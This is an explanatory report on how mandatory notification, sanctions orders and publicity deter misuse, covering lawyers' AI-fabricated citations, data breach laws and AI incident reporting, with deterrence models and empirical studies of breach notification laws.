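# Mandatory notification and publicity as deterrents to AI misuse

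## What notification and publicity remedies are

Notification and publicity remedies are legal measures that make a failure or wrong known to people who might otherwise never hear of it. Some require companies, hospitals or professionals to notify an authority or the people they have harmed. Others make an official finding of wrongdoing public. Lawmakers created most of them to deal with stolen personal data, faulty medical devices and corporate manslaughter, and in the 2020s courts and legislatures began to apply them to artificial intelligence. US judges have ordered lawyers to tell their clients that the lawyers' court filings cited cases invented by a chatbot. Laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful AI models include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

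### Four instruments

A *notification duty* is a standing legal requirement that anyone who suffers or causes a defined failure tell specified people or an authority. Data breach laws are the familiar example. California's took effect in 2003, the first in the United States, and almost all states have since passed something similar, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data breaches* (2025), an analysis of a bill to tighten the law. A business that owns computerised personal information must notify every Californian whose unencrypted details an intruder has taken, or has probably taken. The law used to require notice "in the most expedient time possible", and critics complained that businesses used the vagueness to stall. Since 1 January 2026 businesses have had 30 calendar days from discovery, though Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, notes that they may still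 delay notice for a police investigation or to determine the extent of the breach.

A *notification order* is an order from a court or agency requiring a particular wrongdoer to tell specified people, such as clients or customers, what it did. It applies only after the wrongdoer has been caught. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit against a former head of Alabama's prisons, defence lawyers filed two motions with five false citations from ChatGPT. The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) required three of the lawyers to give a copy of the order to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every case they had pending, and to every lawyer in their own firm.

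A *publication order* requires that a finding of wrongdoing be made public, either by the authority or at the wrongdoer's expense. British courts can order an organisation guilty of corporate manslaughter to publicise its conviction, the particulars of the offence, the fine and the terms of any remedial order. Disobeying is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine, according to the *Explanatory Notes* (2007) to the Act that created the power. Under the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline for judges, a company's shareholders should learn of the conviction, and any comment the offender adds should be clearly separate from the announcement.

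An *incident register* is a public or confidential collection of reported failures that an authority keeps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a public one called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Its reports come from a notification duty. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and five working days if the public needs urgent protection.

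The instruments are often combined, as MAUDE's dependence on compulsory reports suggests. In the Alabama case, Judge Anna Manasco also publicized her order by having the clerk submit it to the *Federal Supplement*, a printed series of federal trial court decisions. She sent it to the state bar too, which licenses lawyers and can discipline them.

### Who hears

It helps to sort these measures by audience, because the same news has different effects depending on who receives it. Breach laws require notice to victims. Device reports and AI incident reports go to a regulator or another state office. Manasco's order went mainly to business partners and courts, who would soon be relying on those three lawyers. British publicity orders inform the general public.

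Some rules require organizations to notify their business partners. A hospital that suspects a medical device contributed to a patient's death must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital reports only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. Under California's breach law, a company that stores data for someone else must notify the data's owner, who then notifies the individuals affected.

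Notices sent to one audience can also reach another, sometimes by design. A Californian business that notifies more than 500 residents of a data breach must inform the state's Attorney General within 15 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Attorney General posts the sample notice on a public website, according to another firm, Fisher Phillips, so a letter to victims becomes a public record. California's AI incident reports, by contrast, go to the state's emergency services office, which may share them with legislators and the governor, perhaps with trade secrets redacted, but may not release them to the public on request, CalMatters (2025) reported. New York also exempts its AI incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. A developer that reports an incident can therefore expect questions from officials but not from customers, unless the news gets out some other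 way.

### Citations that do not exist

Much of the evidence on AI misuse concerns court filings, which are written arguments to a judge. Lawyers support each legal point in a filing by citing earlier decisions. For example, the citation "925 F.3d 1339" refers to page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints the decisions of US appeals courts. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, which has learned from a vast body of text what tends to follow what. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text and argues that even a good predictor of text will produce some falsehoods. When asked for a case that supports a point, a model with no database to consult writes what such a case would look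 like. The format of a citation is regular and easy to learn, but the model can't work out from patterns which case is on which page, because the page numbers are arbitrary.

Two other pressures push the model to answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in a hard exam, because the usual tests reward a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance, and so training favours guessing. Human raters also prefer answers that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists as a cause alongside the statistical ones. This preference seems especially awkward for a lawyer, who usually looks for a case that supports the client. The result is a *hallucinated citation*: a court case, quotation or holding that an AI tool has invented or misstated and that someone has put into a filing.

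The best-known AI-fabricated case is "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which ChatGPT gave to a New York lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit over a knee injury from a serving cart. Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that the supposed decision carried the names of three real judges, a docket number from someone else's case, and a volume and page that belong to an unrelated ruling. It also cited other cases that do not exist, and he called its legal analysis "gibberish".

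Anyone can catch a fabricated case by looking it up on a free website. The lawyer in *Mata* knew of such sites, searched for "Varghese" and could not find it, but did not tell the court. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts' procedural rules, anyone who presents a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. The rule binds people who represent themselves without a lawyer ("pro se" litigants) as well as attorneys. The punishable act is the person's failure to check, so a sanction would have to change that behavior.

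### Four regimes compared

Breach laws, device reporting, court sanctions and AI incident laws all require someone to disclose information, but on quite different terms. The AI laws are the newest. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers of "frontier" models, those built with the most computing power, 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The New York penalties in the table apply to large developers and come from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that goes through the statute section by section. California's SB 53 allows 15 days and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley.

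| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who must speak | Who hears | What silence costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach law (California) | An intruder obtains residents' unencrypted personal data | The business or agency that owns the data | The residents; above 500 of them, also the Attorney General and, through the website, the public | Injured customers can sue for damages |
| Medical device reporting (United States) | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so next time | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | The FDA, the manufacturer or both; the public through MAUDE | The device counts as misbranded, which can lead to seizure and civil penalties |
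| Sanctions order for an AI-tainted filing | A judge finds hallucinated citations and orders notice | The lawyer or litigant whom the order names | Whoever the order lists, such as clients, judges, opponents and colleagues | Contempt of court |
| AI incident reporting (California, New York) | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control over a frontier model that injures someone | Developers of frontier models | A state office; the public sees at most a summary | New York: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation. California: a civil penalty |

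Court orders differ from the other three regimes in the table because a judge who orders notice already knows what happened, so the wrongdoer has little left to hide. The other regimes depend on people to reveal failures that nobody else may have noticed, and some will not. *Under-reporting*, the share of reportable failures that nobody reports, is therefore a bigger problem for breach laws and incident registers than for notification orders. It also makes the number of reports an unreliable measure of success, because a fall can mean fewer failures or more unreported ones.

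The remedies also differ in whether they require fault. A company whose customer data is stolen by hackers must notify its customers even if its security was excellent, and a device maker must report an injury even if its product only may have contributed to it. Castel, acting on his own initiative in *Mata*, had to find bad faith before he could punish anyone. He found it largely in what the lawyers did after the filing, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean when their opponent first questioned the cases. Because a sanctions order reports a judge's finding of misconduct, while a company that sends a breach notice may not have been to blame, there is little reason to expect the two to hurt equally.

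### What disclosure is for

Forcing someone to speak may deter the wrongdoer from doing the same again, deter others who hear of the case, let victims protect themselves, and teach people who never meant any harm about a danger they had overlooked.

Officials often write these rules for purposes other than deterrence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says breach notices let residents limit their losses by changing passwords, watching their accounts or freezing their credit. An analysis for the California State Assembly says SB 53's incident reports help officials track severe events and respond in time. In Britain, by contrast, the Sentencing Council says "The object of a publicity order is deterrence and punishment". The two judges in the AI cases sought both to inform people and to deter misconduct. Castel ordered letters to the client and to the judges whose names ChatGPT had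 used because he saw value in telling the people most directly affected, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty for deterrence. Manasco wanted clients, opponents and courts to be able to protect their own proceedings, and she had her order published to deter others.

This report is about whether notification and publicity deter the wrongdoer and everyone else. A breach law that deterred nobody could still be worth keeping if it saved people from identity theft. A harder problem is that deterring others and teaching them can look identical from outside. A lawyer who reads about *Mata* and starts checking every citation may fear the same humiliation, or may have just learned that chatbots make cases up, which the lawyer in *Mata* testified he had not thought possible. Either would make filings more accurate, but only fear is deterrence. The difference matters for policy because publicity that only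 teaches stops changing behavior once everybody has learned the lesson, while a threat can continue to work.

### Two meanings of "repetition"

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to "deter repetition of the conduct or comparable conduct by others similarly situated". Castel calls these two aims by their usual names. *Specific deterrence* is the effect of a sanction on the later conduct of the person sanctioned, and *general deterrence* is its effect on the conduct of others who learn of it. In the rule, "repetition" refers only to conduct by the person sanctioned, but in ordinary speech "it happened again" can mean that either the same lawyer or a different one filed another invented case.

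If every sanctioned lawyer reformed while the number of offenders grew each month, specific deterrence would look perfect and general deterrence absent. The two also require different evidence. Measuring specific deterrence requires following people who received sanctions and comparing them with similar people who did not, because many one-time offenders would never have reoffended anyway. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reported that, in the Alabama case, an outside law firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings involving the five lawyers under scrutiny and found no other incorrect case reference. Because their record was otherwise so clean, good behaviour afterwards would show very little about the sanction's effect. Measuring general deterrence requires comparing the rate of misconduct among everyone who might have heard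 of the sanction with the rate among people who had not.

When an organisation is involved, it is harder to say who counts as "the same actor". Rule 11 normally holds a law firm responsible for its lawyers' violations, and Judge Castel sanctioned the firm in *Mata* as well as the two lawyers, but Judge Manasco released the firm in the Alabama case. If a third lawyer at the *Mata* firm cited a fake case next year, the firm would be a repeat offender but the lawyer would not. A workable convention is to treat whoever the order or duty names as the actor, which under AI incident laws means the company.

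General deterrence, unlike specific deterrence, also requires that others find out what happened. A developer that reports an incident to New York knows the consequences of reporting, but its competitors may not know about the report. The state's annual summaries, due from 2028, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to Bot Mutiny, so a rival could learn from them that incidents had occurred but not which companies were involved or what consequences they faced.

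## How disclosure could deter, in theory

Anyone who hears about someone else's sanction learns that detection is possible and roughly how severe the penalty is. The standard economic account of deterrence rests on the probability of detection and the severity of the penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, supposed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. On this view, offenders need no unusual psychology, because they differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose.

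Take someone who is neutral about risk, and so treats a 1% chance of losing $1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $10. For that person, misuse pays when

B > p(F + R)

B is what the misuser gains or saves, p is the chance of detection, F is the fine, and R is the loss of clients and reputation. The right-hand side is the *expected sanction*, the chance of detection multiplied by the total loss if detected. Becker converted all punishments into one sum of money. Fluet and Mungan (2020), in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions*, added reputation to his model as a separate term, which is useful here because disclosure acts mostly on R.

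### The cost of skipping a check

Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer can save $800 by not checking the citations in a brief that an AI tool drafted. One unchecked brief in ten contains a hallucinated citation, and a judge or opponent notices one in ten of those, so the chance of being caught, p, is 1%. If the fine, F, is $3,000, the expected fine is only $30, far less than the $800 saved. Checking saves the lawyer money only if F and R together exceed $80,000, so R must exceed $77,000.

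Doubling the fine to $6,000 lowers the reputational loss (R) needed for deterrence only to $74,000, while raising the probability of punishment (p) to 10% lowers it to $5,000. Fluet and Mungan derive the general result that the larger the reputational loss is compared with the fine, the more offenders respond to the likelihood of punishment rather than its severity. Criminologists have long believed that offenders respond more to likelihood, which Becker could explain only by assuming that they enjoy risk.

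Better AI tools would weaken the incentive to check. If only one unchecked brief in a hundred contained a fake, p would fall to 0.1%, and R would have to be $797,000 to make checking worthwhile. Checking would also prevent less harm, so the weaker incentive is not obviously a problem, but lawyers who reasonably stopped checking would pass the remaining fakes on to judges.

A publication order raises R but not p, since printing a name does not help anyone spot the next fake citation, though it may change how likely other people think detection is. A judge also has much less control over R than over the fine. In *On esteem-based incentives*, Mazyaki and van der Weele (2018) note critics' complaint that shaming lets a crowd do the punishing, so its size can't be controlled. The same order might cost one lawyer a client worth millions and another nothing. For people who represent themselves in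 court and have no clients to lose, R may be close to zero, so only the $30 would remain.

A notification duty instead acts on p, the chance that the authorities or the victims hear of a failure. If everyone obeyed the duty, p would rise to 100%. But it raises p only if people obey, and the person who has to report has the most to gain from silence.

### When silence pays

Imagine a company that has suffered a breach nobody outside knows about. Reporting it costs D for certain, in lost customers, legal bills and perhaps a fine. If the company keeps quiet, there is a chance q that the breach comes out anyway, in which case the company bears D and also a penalty S for its silence. Silence therefore costs q(D + S) on average, and reporting is cheaper when D < q(D + S). Rearranged, this is the concealment condition:

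S > D(1 − q)/q

If D is $50,000 and q is 0.2, S must exceed $200,000, four times the cost of disclosure. If only one hidden breach in twenty came out (q = 0.05), S would have to exceed $950,000.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derive the same condition from an offender's decision whether to report himself. In their model, an offender who reports receives a guaranteed sanction r, and one who does not faces a larger sanction s with probability p. He reports only if r is no more than ps. Substituting D for r, D + S for s and q for p gives the inequality above.

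Kaplow and Shavell's main result offers less support for notification duties as deterrents than one might expect. An offender can either confess and receive a penalty r, or stay silent and face a penalty s with probability p. Because he can choose whichever option has the lower expected penalty, adding the option to confess can never increase the penalty he expects. Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting r equal to ps, which leaves deterrence unchanged. The authority then no longer has to investigate people who have confessed, and people who dislike risk face a certain penalty instead of a gamble.

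The penalty for failing to report a breach can give a company a reason to prevent one. Without a duty to report, the breach in the example costs the company $10,000 on average, because it has a one-in-five chance of losing $50,000. If there is a duty with a $100,000 penalty, the company still stays silent, but its average cost rises to $30,000. Once the penalty exceeds $200,000, the company reports the breach and loses the full $50,000, so raising the penalty further has no effect. A duty to report can therefore encourage prevention even when companies disobey it and victims are never told. Whether breach laws have had this effect in practice is an empirical question.

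Kaplow and Shavell also work out how much leniency a confession should earn. The less evidence the authorities have, the larger the discount has to be. In the citation example, a lawyer who finds a fake in his own filed brief faces a 10% chance that somebody else will notice it, and a total loss of $80,000 if they do. Confessing is worthwhile only if it costs him less than $8,000. After the other side has written to say that it cannot find the case, the chance might be 95%, and he should be willing to pay up to $76,000 to confess. A court that wants lawyers to correct the record unprompted would therefore have to be very lenient with those who confess early, since leniency towards late confessors does much less to encourage this.

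### Audits, ignorance and publicity

All of this depends on q, the chance that concealment is discovered. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a regulator that audits companies at random and penalises any unreported breach it finds. Companies report only if the chance of an audit is at least D/(D + S), which is the concealment condition solved for q. Without audits, no penalty is large enough, because nothing else in the model brings a hidden breach to light. In practice, employees, journalists or thieves selling what they stole can also expose a breach, so q is rarely zero, but it may be expensive to raise. In the model, if the penalty only equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator must audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering all of them would need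 about 40,000 audits.

An audit also cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. In their illustrations, Laube and Böhme assume that detection systems miss a fifth of breaches, which they call optimistic. A heavier penalty would let the regulator audit less, but it would also fall on companies that did not know they had been breached. Exempting those companies would give them a reason not to look for breaches. Kaplow and Shavell mention a similar case, in which a firm does not realise that one of its chemicals is on the list of regulated toxic substances. Under-reporting by hospitals and companies can therefore reflect both concealment and ignorance, and only concealment responds to the concealment condition.

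The condition also implies that publicity discourages reporting. If the authority publishes every report, D goes up, and if D doubles to $100,000, the penalty for silence has to double as well, to $400,000. Publicity therefore encourages companies to prevent failures, but also to hide those that occur. A confidential register keeps D low and should collect more reports, but it gives up most of the reputational threat. Laube and Böhme conclude that compulsory reporting to an authority makes most sense where disclosure costs the company little, detection is good, and one company's breach endangers others. Even then, they add, the authority has to turn the reports into useful advice.

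New York's rules on AI incidents favor confidential reporting. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. If a hidden incident had a one-in-five chance of coming out, that penalty would be enough to induce reporting only from a developer that expected the report to cost it less than $250,000. Exempting the reports from freedom of information requests should help to keep that cost down, but reporting an incident serious enough to qualify might well cost a developer more than $250,000, even if only officials heard about it.

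### People who do not calculate

A lawyer who forgets to check a citation is not weighing $800 against anything. Becker anticipated a similar objection, and wrote that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". It needs only that people tend to offend less when offending gets riskier or more expensive. This probably applies to a hurried lawyer who half knows that chatbots are unreliable. It does not apply to someone who believes the risk is zero, as the lawyer in *Mata* seems to have done, because any R multiplied by zero is zero.

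However, the threat of sanctions can reduce mistakes by influencing the people who supervise the work. A managing partner who reads about a sanctioned firm can require a second lawyer to look up every case, even if the associate drafting the brief never thinks about sanctions. Kaplow and Shavell's model allows for this, because its results hold when a firm chooses its precautions and harm follows only some of the time.

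Another reply is that publicity can remind careless people to check their work without frightening them. A lawyer who reads about another lawyer's embarrassment over false citations may check her own without thinking about her reputation. This would reduce errors, and it may well be the main effect of publicity on honest people. But it would work about as well if the story left out the offender's name, so naming offenders needs some other justification.

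### Whether stigma thins

R exists only because other people act on the news, whether or not it makes them indignant. Rasmusen (1996) models employers who care only about profit but still have reason to avoid convicted workers, because people who are more likely to commit crimes also tend to be less productive. In this kind of model, a conviction hurts a worker because it is evidence of lower productivity.

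Evidence of this sort might carry less stigma as cases multiply. Harel and Klement (2007), in *The economics of stigma*, distinguish two reasons for shunning someone. "Willing" stigmatizers refuse to deal with a person they believe has committed an offence, whether or not that person has been caught. "Unwilling" stigmatizers do not care about the offence and only want to avoid association with somebody whom others look down on. They will deal with someone else as long as an alternative is easy to find.

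As an invented example, suppose a client would pay $700 to avoid having a publicly sanctioned lawyer, and that finding and interviewing each alternative costs $500. If one lawyer in a hundred has a published sanction, finding a clean one costs about $505 on average, and the client leaves. If half of them do, it costs $1,000 and the client stays, so R has shrunk although the order is just as public. Harel and Klement show that more detection can therefore mean less deterrence, provided that unwilling stigmatizers make up a large enough share of the population. In an earlier paper, *The Economics of Shame* (2005), they extend the argument to shaming penalties and find that making the penalties harsher can backfire in the same way.

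Other economists have found related ways for stigma to weaken. In Blume's model, stigma also becomes easier to bear as more people carry it, and long-lasting stigma can raise the crime rate. One likely reason is that permanent marks accumulate, and a searchable court order lasts a long time. Mungan (2016), in *Stigma Dilution and Over-Criminalization*, argues that punishing acts that reveal little about a person's character weakens the stigma of a criminal record for everyone. By the same logic, a published order would be a weaker warning if judges published one as readily for a single misquoted sentence as for six invented cases.

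Fluet and Mungan give the best reply. In their model R is the difference between what people think of someone with a record and what they think of someone without one, and better detection makes a clean record mean more. They write the loss as

R = Δ × N / (1 − p(1 − N))

where N is the share of people who obey the rule, p is here the chance that an offender is found out, and Δ is how much better the average law-abiding person is than the average offender, in whatever respect clients or employers care about. If 80% obey and almost no offender is detected, R is about 0.80Δ. If half of the offenders are detected it rises to 0.89Δ, and with perfect detection it is the whole of Δ. Now suppose that half are detected but only 50% of people obey. R falls to 0.67Δ, assuming that Δ itself does not change.

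So a growing list of named offenders should strengthen the stigma if it grows because courts are catching more of them, and weaken it if it grows because more people are offending. The formula also implies that publicity cannot create a norm where nobody already obeys, because N is then zero and a record carries no stigma. Fluet and Mungan show that when some people would behave well anyway and formal punishment is expensive enough to impose, publicising offenders without fining them can be the best policy. The legal profession seems well suited to this approach, since most lawyers presumably do check their work.

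Much then depends on why clients leave. A client who reads that a lawyer filed invented cases learns something about how careful that lawyer is, which fits Fluet and Mungan's account. A corporate legal department that drops a firm to avoid awkward questions from its board fits Harel and Klement's account, and that department will worry less once every large firm has had a similar embarrassment.

### People with nothing left to lose

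Publicity may also deter the same person less the second time. If the first published order costs a lawyer $77,000 in business, the wary clients will already have left before a second order, which might cost only $10,000. With p still at 1% and the fine at $3,000, the expected sanction is $130, and skipping the check is profitable again.

A court can respond by raising the formal penalty, as New York does by tripling the maximum for repeat violations. In the example, the second fine would have to be $70,000, more than many judges would consider, although a suspended licence could have the same effect. A notification order could deter without such a large fine. The Alabama order went to the judges and opponents in the three lawyers' other cases, who are best placed to check the lawyers' next citations. If that attention raised p from 1% to 10%, the expected sanction would be $1,300 even with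 the smaller R, and checking would be worthwhile. A notification order can therefore restore some of the deterrence lost after a publication order.

Publicity that fails to deter still does harm. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025) point out in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* that shame is painful, so when people keep breaking a rule, their shame adds to the total harm to society.

### Telling the accounts apart

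If people weigh the consequences before misusing AI, publicity should change the behaviour of lawyers who could lose clients and have little effect on people representing themselves. A court that began checking every filing with citation software should see a bigger improvement than one that doubled its fines, whatever the usual fine is, and the difference should be greatest where reputation matters most. Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants is a weaker test of deterrence than it seems, though, because lawyers also read more legal news, so publicity teaches and reminds them more.

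How long an improvement lasts and whether it depends on naming offenders are better clues. A reminder's effect should fade within weeks or months and return with the next story, whereas people need to learn a lesson only once. A reminder should also work as well without the offender's name. Fear should disappear if judges become known for letting people off. The cleanest experiment would send some lawyers an account of a case with the name and the sanction, others the same account without them, and a third group nothing.

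If publicity does less harm to each lawyer as more are named, the change should show up in lost business before it shows up in court filings. For the same conduct, the hundredth lawyer named should lose fewer clients than the first. This decline in lost clients should be steepest where offending, rather than detection, has grown. If repeated publicity also loses its effect on the same person, people should reoffend more readily after a second published sanction than after a first, unless the order also went to the judges and opponents who would handle their next cases.

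If companies conceal failures, they should report more of them when a regulator audits more or penalises silence more heavily, even if the number of failures stays the same, and fewer when the regulator starts to publish the reports. To tell such a drop from a real improvement in safety, somebody would have to count the failures without relying on the companies, for example by tracing stolen data back to its source or auditing a random sample.

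## Natural experiments: data breach notification laws

Economists who study data breaches rarely have an independent count of that kind, so they have relied on differences in when notification laws took effect. The 50 US states and the District of Columbia introduced these laws at different times between 2003 and 2018. This created a *natural experiment*, in which a rule reaches some places, firms or periods and not others, so the two groups can be compared. In 2007, for example, Colorado had a notification law and New Mexico did not, so events in New Mexico give some indication of what would have happened in Colorado without one.

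California had the only state data breach notification law until 2005. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti) counts eight more states that adopted one that year, 19 in 2006 and 17 over the next three years. Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in 2018.

The comparison is fair only if states did not pass laws in response to worsening identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Some legislatures took less than three months to bring a bill into force and others two and a half years, and states with a lot of identity theft were neither quicker nor earlier than the rest. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the California bill, listed a spelling error and an unrelated concern with digital signatures among the reasons it became law. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease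 Firm Data Breaches?*, are less sure of this, and accept that laws tended to come earlier in states where consumers used electronic data heavily and consumer protection was already strong.

These laws also protect a state's residents wherever the company is, which makes it harder to compare states. From 2003, a shop in Oregon that lost Californians' personal data had to notify them, years before Oregon had its own law. Because California's law already covered some Oregon companies, comparing the two states will probably understate any effect.

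### Two ways to build the comparison

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in one place with the change in another. Kesari illustrates the method in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023). Identity theft reports in Colorado fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people in 2006, the year of its law, to 89 in 2007. In New Mexico they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's reports had also risen by 4.5, they would have reached 97, so the estimated effect of the law is 89 − 97, or eight fewer reports per 100,000.

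Everything rests on that "if". Researchers call it the parallel trends assumption, and they check it by asking whether the two places moved together in the years before the law. With 50 states and many years, they usually fit an equation:

Y = βL + state + year + error

Y is the number of reports in one state in one year, and L is 1 if the state has a law and 0 if it does not. The state term accounts for permanent differences between states, such as California's size. The year term accounts for changes that affect all states at once, such as a national crime wave. β is the average difference in reports associated with having a law.

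This equation can give misleading estimates when states adopt laws at different times, because it also uses states that already have laws as controls for states that are just passing them. If the older laws are still taking effect, outcomes in the control states are improving too, and the new law can look less effective than it is.

When no single state moves in parallel with the one being studied, researchers can use *synthetic control*, which builds a comparison from a weighted average of other states. Suppose a state had 100 reports per 100,000 people in every year before its law. No other state matches it, but one had 80 every year and another had 120, so their average can stand in for it. After the law, the real state has 105 reports, while the other two have 90 and 130. Their average is 110, so the estimated effect is five fewer reports per 100,000 people. In practice, a computer chooses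 the states and weights that reproduce the real state's past as closely as possible.

The method needs many years of data from before a state's law, and other states without a law for comparison. Kesari could not include California because its law came too soon after the data begin, and no states without a law remained to compare with the last few to adopt one.

### Effects on identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft reports made to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, grouped by half-year into 800 observations. Their working paper estimates that notification laws reduced reports by 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The version published in 2011 gives 6.1%, the figure that later authors cite. The working paper's estimate was about 4% and only marginally significant when they measured reports per head instead of the logarithm of the total.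 Reports nationwide rose from 54 to 99 per 100,000 people between 2002 and 2008, so at best the laws slightly reduced a fast-growing problem.

A 5.7% fall is more impressive than it sounds, because the FTC's figures also include identity thefts that start with a lost wallet or stolen mail. In the surveys and case files that Romanosky and colleagues cite, companies were the source of roughly 27% to 35% of traceable thefts. If notification laws affect only thefts that start with companies, they would have prevented about a fifth of them.

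Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis with annual data. For 2005 to 2010, they found a 5% fall, nearly the same as before. For 2005 to 2019, the estimate shrank to 3%, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and they conclude that the laws did little in the longer term.

Their year-by-year estimates are less clear-cut than that conclusion. The estimated fall in the number of thefts is about 9% in the year after a law, 22% in the fourth year and 30% in the tenth, but the margins of error widen and include zero from the sixth year. On their other measure, the logarithm of thefts, the fall never reaches 10% and is never statistically significant. It is unclear from these figures whether the early fall wore off or became too hard to detect.

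Kesari thought "breach notification law" was too coarse a category. Every state requires letters to victims, but some also require notice to the state attorney general, and some set a deadline or let victims sue. Kesari applied synthetic control to FTC reports from 2000 to 2020 and estimated the effect of each provision separately.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports per 100,000 people | Percentage change |
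|---|---|---|
| Baseline duty to notify victims | −4.50 | −5.55% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.71% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −7.88 | −9.32% |
| Victims' right to sue | −3.66 | −3.40% |
| Duty extends to encrypted data, for instance when the key is stolen too | −15.65 | −11.46% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +5.15 | +4.91% |

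Kesari summarises the baseline duty and the right to sue as reducing reports by 3% to 5%, but the table shows a slightly larger reduction for the baseline duty. The table gives no margins of error, and results varied considerably around the averages. In Texas and Florida, for example, reports rose after the first notification laws. In a later passage, Kesari writes that there is little evidence the baseline duty affected report rates.

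State laws also combine provisions. Arizona requires a company that loses the data of more than 1,000 people to tell both the attorney general and the three big credit agencies. The second and third rows of the table may therefore partly measure the same thing.

The direction of some effects depends on the method. In a 2016 regression study that Kesari discusses, Sullivan and Maniff also found less identity theft where laws required notice to regulators and credit agencies or gave a right to sue. But they found more identity theft where laws had a time limit, covered encrypted data or exempted low-risk breaches, the opposite of Kesari's results. Their data stop in 2015, and they measured how provisions correlate with theft across states, without building a comparison group to resemble each state.

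An earlier study by Kesari (2022) looked at California alone. In 2016 the state began to require breach letters in a set format, with clear headings for what had happened and what the reader could do. Vaaler and Greenwood report that medical identity theft, in which a criminal uses somebody's details to claim from an insurer, fell significantly afterwards. The new format made letters easier to use and probably cost companies little, so it is a better test of whether notices help victims than of whether they deter companies. A 2015 California bill also dealt with encryption, which could have contributed to the fall.

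### Effects on breaches

If notification laws deter carelessness, breaches should become rarer. Romanosky and colleagues decided against counting breaches, because a law also forces companies to reveal some they would have kept quiet. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and the public hears of 40. If a law deters ten breaches and brings half of the remaining 90 to light, the public hears of 45, and the law seems to have increased breaches.

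Vaaler and Greenwood studied whether notification laws reduced breaches in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019. They used a list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit that collects reports of breaches from state and federal agencies and the press. The list had more than 9,000 entries by 2022. They found no clear change in either the number of breaches or the number of records exposed. The central estimates were 4% fewer breaches and 16% more records, both well within the range of chance. They also found no significant fall when they looked separately at hacks, employee errors, companies outside the S&P 500, and states where victims can sue.

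Vaaler and Greenwood also tried to deal with the visibility problem. Fourteen states began to publish breaches during the period, which made them easier for the Clearinghouse to find. They reran the analysis without reports from state attorneys general, and again with only healthcare breaches, which mostly come from federal sources. The results were much the same. These checks remove only part of the bias, because journalists also hear about breaches from the letters that the laws require.

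A more serious weakness is imprecision. Vaaler and Greenwood describe their results as precisely estimated nulls, meaning that they have shown the effect to be close to zero, but their standard errors are large. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% fewer to 21% more for breaches, and from about 70% fewer to more than four times as many for exposed records. They treat any effect smaller than 36% of a standard deviation as negligible, so a law that cut exposed records by four-fifths would count as having no effect. They concede that they would need 2.6 to 5.5 times as much data for good estimates of breach counts, and they advise caution about declaring the laws ineffective.

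The estimate for records also combines comparisons that gave opposite results. The number of records fell by more than three-quarters in early-adopting states relative to states that passed laws later, but this comparison made up only 15% of the total. Comparisons with states that already had laws showed rises. A newer method designed for staggered adoption showed no drop, so the large fall may well be noise. Still, the overall result does not prove that notification laws deter nobody.

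### What companies changed

Deterrence should show up in the precautions companies take, whether or not anyone later attacks them. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, looked for it in web servers, the programs that deliver websites to visitors. A server normally sends its name and version number with each page, and the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, has kept those details. Most websites ran on Apache, a server that did not update itself, so someone had to decide to install each security fix. Companies with older server software were also more likely to be hacked.

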